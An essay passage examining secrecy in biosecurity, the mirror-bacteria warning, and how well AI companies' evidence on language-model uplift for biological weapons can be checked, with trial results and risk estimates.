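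Secrecy can also make biological research more dangerous. In *Bioinfohazards*, Crawford and colleagues recall that in 1972 a graduate student told other students about an experiment her laboratory might do with a tumour virus. Another scientist then warned her supervisor, Paul Berg, about a danger the laboratory had not fully thought through. If the student had kept quiet, nobody would have raised that danger.

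A case described by Lewis and colleagues bears most directly on Thorstad's argument. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently could not neutralise. They withheld its genetic sequence to prevent misuse, which also limited how many groups could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received samples, they found that the toxin was less novel than the first team had thought and that an existing antitoxin worked against it. The original researchers had acted responsibly on what they knew, but withholding the sequence made it harder for others to discover that the threat was less serious than it looked. One case cannot show how often this happens, but it does show that experts who sincerely withhold a frightening result can be wrong about it, and that outside scrutiny can find the error.

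People in the field also have other reasons for keeping quiet. Gregory Lewis, the first author of that paper, replied under *Bioinfohazards* that the main motive for discretion is often, "perhaps usually", something other than information hazards. Governments and industry have entrenched interests in these subjects, and a clumsy newcomer could alienate the people whose support a policy needs. The head of biosecurity grants at the philanthropic organisation Effective Giving, commenting under the governance post, cited the time it takes to publish, relations with donors and public relations as reasons. These may be sensible reasons for discretion, but they do much less to justify asking a critic to trust evidence he cannot see.

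### Can insiders share part of a threat?

Lewis and colleagues recommend disclosing information in whatever way most disadvantages attackers relative to defenders, and they want more options between full openness and full secrecy.

The simplest option is to describe a threat only by its effects. Bakerlee and Alexanian consider it fairly safe to discuss an imaginary respiratory virus, "SARS-CoV-X", that is as contagious as measles, kills 99% of the people it infects and resists all current vaccines, as long as nobody speculates about the underlying biology. Planners can use this description to consider whether hospitals and food supplies would hold up. But they have to assume that the virus exists, which leaves Thorstad's question of whether anyone could make one unanswered.

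Confidential review could address that question. Atanda and colleagues, at the research organisation RAND, propose a graded system for their own centre. Researchers score how likely misuse is and how bad it would be. Depending on the result, they publish in full, leave out methods and sensitive data, share the findings only with people who need them, or do not do the research. An independent group may advise, but "all decisions remain internal to the Center", so a critic would want more independence.

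The scoring would also need to be finer. Atanda and colleagues warn that their lowest band can include likelihoods of both 0.01% and 1%, although the difference may change the expected harm by orders of magnitude. These were also the median estimates of superforecasters and biorisk experts, respectively, for extinction from engineered pathogens in the 2022 tournament. A reviewer who only confirmed that a threat was "very unlikely but catastrophic" would not resolve Thorstad's disagreement with Ord.

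Reviewers can also leak. Bakerlee and Alexanian note that vetting people for trustworthiness is hard, citing Aldrich Ames, the CIA officer who spied for Moscow. An expert on RAND's panel said that information is very difficult to control once a government has it. This is a fair reason to hesitate before briefing an intelligence agency, but a weaker objection to showing a few well-chosen scientists enough to estimate a probability.

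The governance post suggests a restricted online forum, plus a clearer manual and a hotline for people unsure what they may discuss. A forum would help junior researchers who now have to defer. It would help outsiders less, since insiders would presumably decide whom to admit, and each new member would raise the chance that one person wrongly decides to publish (the unilateralist's curse).

### Mirror bacteria

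In one prominent case, scientists worked on a frightening threat model in private and then published it. Many of the molecules of life come in left- and right-handed forms, and living things consistently use one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody has made one, and *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, *Science*, December 2024) warned against doing so. The immune systems of people, animals and plants might largely fail to recognise such bacteria, and the viruses and other organisms that normally keep bacteria in check might not be able to attack them. The J. Craig Venter Institute's *Researchers call for global discussion about possible risks from mirror bacteria* said that the paper had 38 authors in nine countries and that the ability to make mirror bacteria was at least a decade away.

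James Smith, one of the authors, described the private stage to 80,000 Hours. A working group began to form in mid-2024 under the biologists Jack Szostak and John Glass. The organisers asked leading immunologists, ecologists and synthetic biologists to find a flaw in the argument, and none of them could rule out a catastrophe. Some members had previously hoped to create mirror life. Kate Adamala, the paper's first author, had been part of a project that received a US government grant in 2019 to try to make mirror cells.

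The group also had to decide whether a warning would do more harm than good. Its *Technical report on mirror bacteria feasibility and risks* says that drawing attention to a threat is not always the best way to reduce it, but gives two reasons for publicizing this one. Well-meaning scientists were likely to build mirror bacteria eventually if nobody warned them of the danger. A malicious group, for the time being, would find it very hard to build them alone, because success within a decade would take an effort comparable to the Human Genome Project. Publication would give such a group little practical help, while funders and scientists could agree to stop well short of the dangerous step.

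These reasons would not apply to a weapon that a small team could make today, so the decision is not a precedent for publishing everything. But it shows that experts can publish a threat model for an extreme biological risk, including who might build the organism, what obstacles they would face and where the science is uncertain. One reader of the *Technical report on mirror bacteria feasibility and risks* commented on the Effective Altruism Forum that a single public worst case was healthier than the whole subject being "shrouded in secrecy".

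Publication also let others disagree. In *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, the molecular biologist Ting Zhu, whose laboratory makes mirror-image molecules, says that mirror organisms lie "far beyond the reach of present-day science". He and others think it is premature to call for a broad moratorium on early-stage research. They object mainly to the timing and to which experiments would be restricted, which does not show that a mirror bacterium would be harmless. Smith himself told 80,000 Hours that most synthetic biologists working on making one expect it to take 10 to 30 years.

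Others have broadly supported the warning. According to Smith, nearly 100 people signed a statement in February 2025 that nobody should create mirror life if the risks are as bad as they seem. They signed it at a meeting for the fiftieth anniversary of the Asilomar conference on the safety of recombinant DNA. He also says that a German biological safety committee reaffirmed the key assessments and that UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on making mirror cells. Smith directs a fund that works to reduce this risk, so he is not a neutral source on how the warning was received, but these are the kind of outside bodies whose judgement Thorstad had asked for.

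The private stage also has critics. *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) records concern that Asilomar excluded the public, and draws a lesson about "the perils of secrecy and delayed engagement" from later arguments over gain-of-function research. The mirror-life group kept its circle small for some months, then opened the discussion while there was still plenty of time to act.

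The episode gives outsiders some reason to take private warnings seriously, because a threat that a small group had discussed in confidence held up fairly well when others examined it. But it lends little support to the older estimates. Smith said that nobody had looked into the danger properly before 2024, so mirror bacteria are unlikely to be the evidence behind Ord's 1 in 30 estimate, or the secret that insiders were keeping from Thorstad in 2023.

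## Does the critique apply to claims about AI and biological weapons?

Companies that build large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also rely partly on private evidence when they warn about biological risks. They test for uplift, or how much a model improves someone's ability to do a harmful task compared with tools such as web search. They publish some results and withhold details that might help an attacker.

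Thorstad's complaint about secrecy, in Part 9 of his series, concerned biosecurity experts, not AI companies. He turned to language models in Parts 15 and 16. In *Epistemics (Part 10)*, from December 2025, he lists AI and biosecurity as two threats that longtermists, who give great weight to humanity's distant future, believe pose a significant near-term existential risk. He says they have offered too little evidence for this. He doesn't discuss whether AI makes biological attacks easier.

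In the post, Thorstad mainly responds to an argument he often meets, that even a 1% chance of an enormous catastrophe justifies action. He answers that people have to argue for the 1% too, because most dramatic claims about the future deserve a far lower probability. The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell, one of his targets, objected in the comments that he had only been explaining how expected value works and that his numbers were illustrations. Both points seem right. A small chance of disaster can justify precautions, but someone still has to give a reason to think the chance is 1% and not one in a billion.

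### The 2023 dispute over Anthropic's evidence

Other critics have objected to secret evidence about AI. The 2023 essay *Propaganda or Science* examined every biological citation in a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI. The paper argued that some future models would be too dangerous to release for anyone to download and modify.

According to the essay, evidence that such models add to the danger must show both that they supply information people cannot easily find elsewhere and that the lack of this information is a serious obstacle to making a weapon. Textbooks on atomic physics are of little use to a would-be bomb-maker who has no enriched uranium. If 99.9% of the difficulty of making a biological weapon lay in something other than knowledge, a perfect tutor could remove only the remaining 0.1%.

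The best evidence Thorstad found came from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. In 2023, Anthropic reported that biosecurity experts had spent more than 150 hours testing its models. It concluded that a model without safeguards could help someone misuse biology more than the internet alone would. It said the effect was probably small but growing fast enough to become a real danger within two to three years.

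Anthropic published these conclusions without the data behind them, so readers could not tell what "small" meant, or whether the experts had also spent 150 hours looking for the same information online. The critic called the company's statements "more than zero evidence" but a poor basis for policy. This is close to Thorstad's complaint that outsiders cannot judge evidence they are not allowed to see. One important difference is that researchers can test a claim about uplift by giving a model to some people and not to others, whereas they cannot run a trial of human extinction.

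The essay also criticised research that had no control group. A co-author of one of the papers it criticised, commenting as "a g", agreed that without a comparison group that used Google, the paper did not show that the open models of the time significantly increased the risk from non-experts. But the commenter still expected more capable models to do so. The commenter also rejected the essay's use of the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people, as a measure of the possible harm, because the main worry is disease that spreads from person to person.

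That exchange went fairly well, and it was possible only because the paper had described its method. Readers saw what was missing, and the paper's authors conceded the point. Nobody outside Anthropic could check the 150 hours of testing in this way.

### What have trials found since?

A year later, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed studies of language models and of AI tools built for biology. It found that the research was still at an early stage, often speculative, or limited in its methods and transparency. The available studies suggested that existing models posed no immediate risk.

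Peppin and colleagues asked for more precise threat models and for better experiments, with clear controls and realistic conditions. Infohazard norms make it hard to publish precise threat models. Experiments are easier to discuss in public, because researchers can report how many people succeeded at a task without explaining how to do it.

Several teams have now run such experiments, and their results depend heavily on whether people work at a computer or at a laboratory bench. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology questions to answer on a computer. Those with access to language models were about four times as accurate as those without, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. However, they did worse than the models did alone, so the novices' involvement seems to have lowered performance.

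Laboratory work has produced much weaker results. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without AI help in a real laboratory. About 5.2% of the AI group completed a core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group with only the internet. This difference, roughly four people compared with five, is not statistically significant.

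With so few successes, the trial could have missed a large effect. Even if ten people in the AI group had finished, twice as many as in the other group, the difference would not have been statistically significant. Hong and colleagues also estimated that AI help made success on a typical single task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have cut the success rate by a quarter or more than doubled it. The models tested are also now about a year and a half old, which is a long time in this field.

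The trial is still good evidence that a mid-2025 chatbot could not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers. It is much weaker evidence about the chatbots of late 2026, and it provides almost no evidence about trained biologists.

AI help for trained biologists may matter more than help for novices, because someone who already knows the field can ask better questions and is more likely to notice a wrong answer. In 2024, OpenAI tested GPT-4 in a written exercise with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised the biologists' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. There seems to be no published laboratory trial of whether AI helps experienced biologists, who would need the least help to make a biological weapon.

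RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* argues that models released in 2024 already increased the risk, and that safety assessments are falsely reassuring when they assume that would-be attackers lack tacit knowledge, the practical skill that is hard to put into words. Its evidence includes conversations in which three models gave accurate instructions. Such conversations can't show whether the reader could have found the instructions elsewhere or could carry them out. Controlled trials are designed to test this. The trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that beginners still struggle with lab work even when they have good advice, though it was too small to prove RAND wrong.

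### What do companies publish?

In 2025, Anthropic explained its concern and addressed sceptics directly. It noted that every leading AI company's safety framework mentions biorisk, and admitted that the subject is not an obvious priority for general-purpose chatbots. It placed the danger "firmly in the category of low-probability/high-impact scenarios" and said it did not want to be alarmist.

Earlier that year Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections, which it designed for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons such as a pandemic pathogen. Anthropic calls this level of danger ASL-3. The reason it gave for the decision, as quoted in Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, was that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". Being unable to rule out a danger is a sensible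 reason for caution but only slight evidence that the danger exists, so anyone who cites the decision as proof of high risk is claiming more than Anthropic did.

Anthropic has also become more open about its results. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), a safety report that accompanied the model, describes a written planning exercise with 33 biologists who had doctorates or similar training. Those who used the model scored an average of 0.64 out of 1, and those with only the internet scored 0.37. The difference was statistically significant, but the graders did not consider even the best plan fully workable.

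This is far better than the 2023 statement because an outsider can see the number of participants, the comparison group and the size of the effect, and can object that a written plan is not a weapon. The outsider would need to read the plans to check the grading, but nobody should expect Anthropic to publish them.

The company's 2023 forecast covered the next two to three years, a period that ended in mid-2026. The forecast looks partly right. Models now give trained people measurable help with planning, but nobody has publicly shown that this help gets an attacker past the practical obstacles, which was the second test that *Propaganda or Science* proposed.

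Other companies have disclosed less. Meta said in 2025 that it had run an uplift trial with novices for one of its Llama 4 models, but gave no results. A reviewer who went through the companies' documents in 2026 found that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had published nothing about biological testing. Users can download and alter both companies' models, and can remove the safeguards quite cheaply. Meta's silence is hard to defend as protection against an information hazard, because the overall result of a trial would help an attacker very little.

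Partial disclosure can also leave the main question open. Before OpenAI released its o1-preview model in 2024, it reported that the model was significantly more useful than Google to trained experts planning an attack, but did not meaningfully help novices. *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, a forum post from that year, questioned whether the published tests supported the claim about novices, who would need coaching and troubleshooting for hands-on work. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The post raised the possibility that OpenAI had *understated* a risk. Secrecy about tests can hide either reassuring or alarming evidence, and a critic who sees only the conclusion can't tell which.

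### Who can check the rest?

Governments can examine some of what companies keep private. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests leading models itself, and reported in 2025 that some had become better than people with doctorates at troubleshooting laboratory problems. Its staff can look at dangerous answers without publishing them. This is close to the independent review that Thorstad says biosecurity insiders declined, although the institute reviews what AI models can do, not whether a pandemic could end humanity.

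Outside researchers have also tried to standardise what companies report. In 2025 McCaslin and colleagues published STREAM, a reporting standard that starts with chemical and biological tests. Companies that follow it explain how a test relates to a real threat, how it was scored, how hard the testers tried to get the model's best performance, and how people did on the same test. They can report most of this without publishing dangerous test questions. Epoch AI, an outside group, has used such information to compare what eight AI developers did, or failed to do, to test for biological risk.

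External auditors could also confirm that a company ran the tests it described and kept its safeguards switched on. A different kind of expert would have to judge whether the tests predict what a real attacker could do.

Thorstad's complaint therefore applies only partly to AI companies. It fairly described Anthropic's evidence in 2023. It applies less now that Anthropic publishes controlled comparisons and a government body can run its own tests, but it still applies to companies that report running a trial without giving the results.

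### From uplift to existential risk

A commenter on another forum post, *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism risk*, noticed that Thorstad was writing mostly about existential risk. Someone can therefore accept everything AI companies say about uplift and still agree with him.

The best estimates of catastrophic risk come from *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams et al., 2025), which surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if language models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. It fell to 0.4% if the models also had safeguards and screening of synthetic DNA orders was mandatory.

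Leading models have since far outscored expert virologists on a test of this kind, so at least part of the condition has come true. The risk isn't necessarily 1.5% now, because the experts who gave that figure were guessing how test scores would translate into attacks, and the laboratory trials suggest that they translate poorly for novices. The 0.4% estimate also depends on attackers being unable to switch to a capable open model with its safeguards removed.

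An epidemic with 100,000 deaths would kill about one person in 80,000. Using the risk of such an epidemic to estimate existential risk requires knowing what share of these epidemics would go on to end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The table works backwards from two estimates, Ord's 1 in 30 per century and one a hundred times lower, and assumes that the yearly risk stays constant for 100 years.

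| Yearly risk of an epidemic with 100,000 deaths | Expected number in a century | Share that must be existential to give 1 in 30 | Share that must be existential to give 1 in 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% (baseline) | 0.3 | 11% | 0.11% |
| 0.4% (AI abilities with safeguards) | 0.4 | 8% | 0.08% |
| 1.5% (AI abilities alone) | 1.5 | 2% | 0.02% |

If AI makes large epidemics five times as common and the share that become existential catastrophes stays the same, existential risk also rises fivefold, which would be serious from any starting point. But that share might well fall, because the extra attacks could come mostly from people with little skill, whose weapons would tend to be less extreme. The survey doesn't settle whether the share would fall, and uplift trials don't measure it.

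Warnings from AI companies often concern harms well short of extinction. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who fears that if many disturbed people gain "an easy way to kill millions of people", one of them will eventually use it. In an interview that Thorstad quotes, Ord worries about a worse case, in which cheap biotechnology reaches someone with "omnicidal tendencies". AI might enable more people to attempt an attack, and uplift trials are a reasonable way to find out whether it does.

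A larger pool still has to contain someone who wants to kill everyone, and a pathogen that could do it has to exist. In *Epistemics (Part 2)*, Thorstad notes that Aum Shinrikyo's own doctors expected to survive Armageddon and rebuild medicine afterwards. He adds that a group hoping to outlive its own pandemic, with a vaccine or a remote shelter, would have to rely on protection that other people could probably get too. An attack by such a group might still kill millions, but these points bear on the 11% or 2% that Ord's figure would require. An AI company could publish all its results without giving outsiders a reason to accept either percentage.
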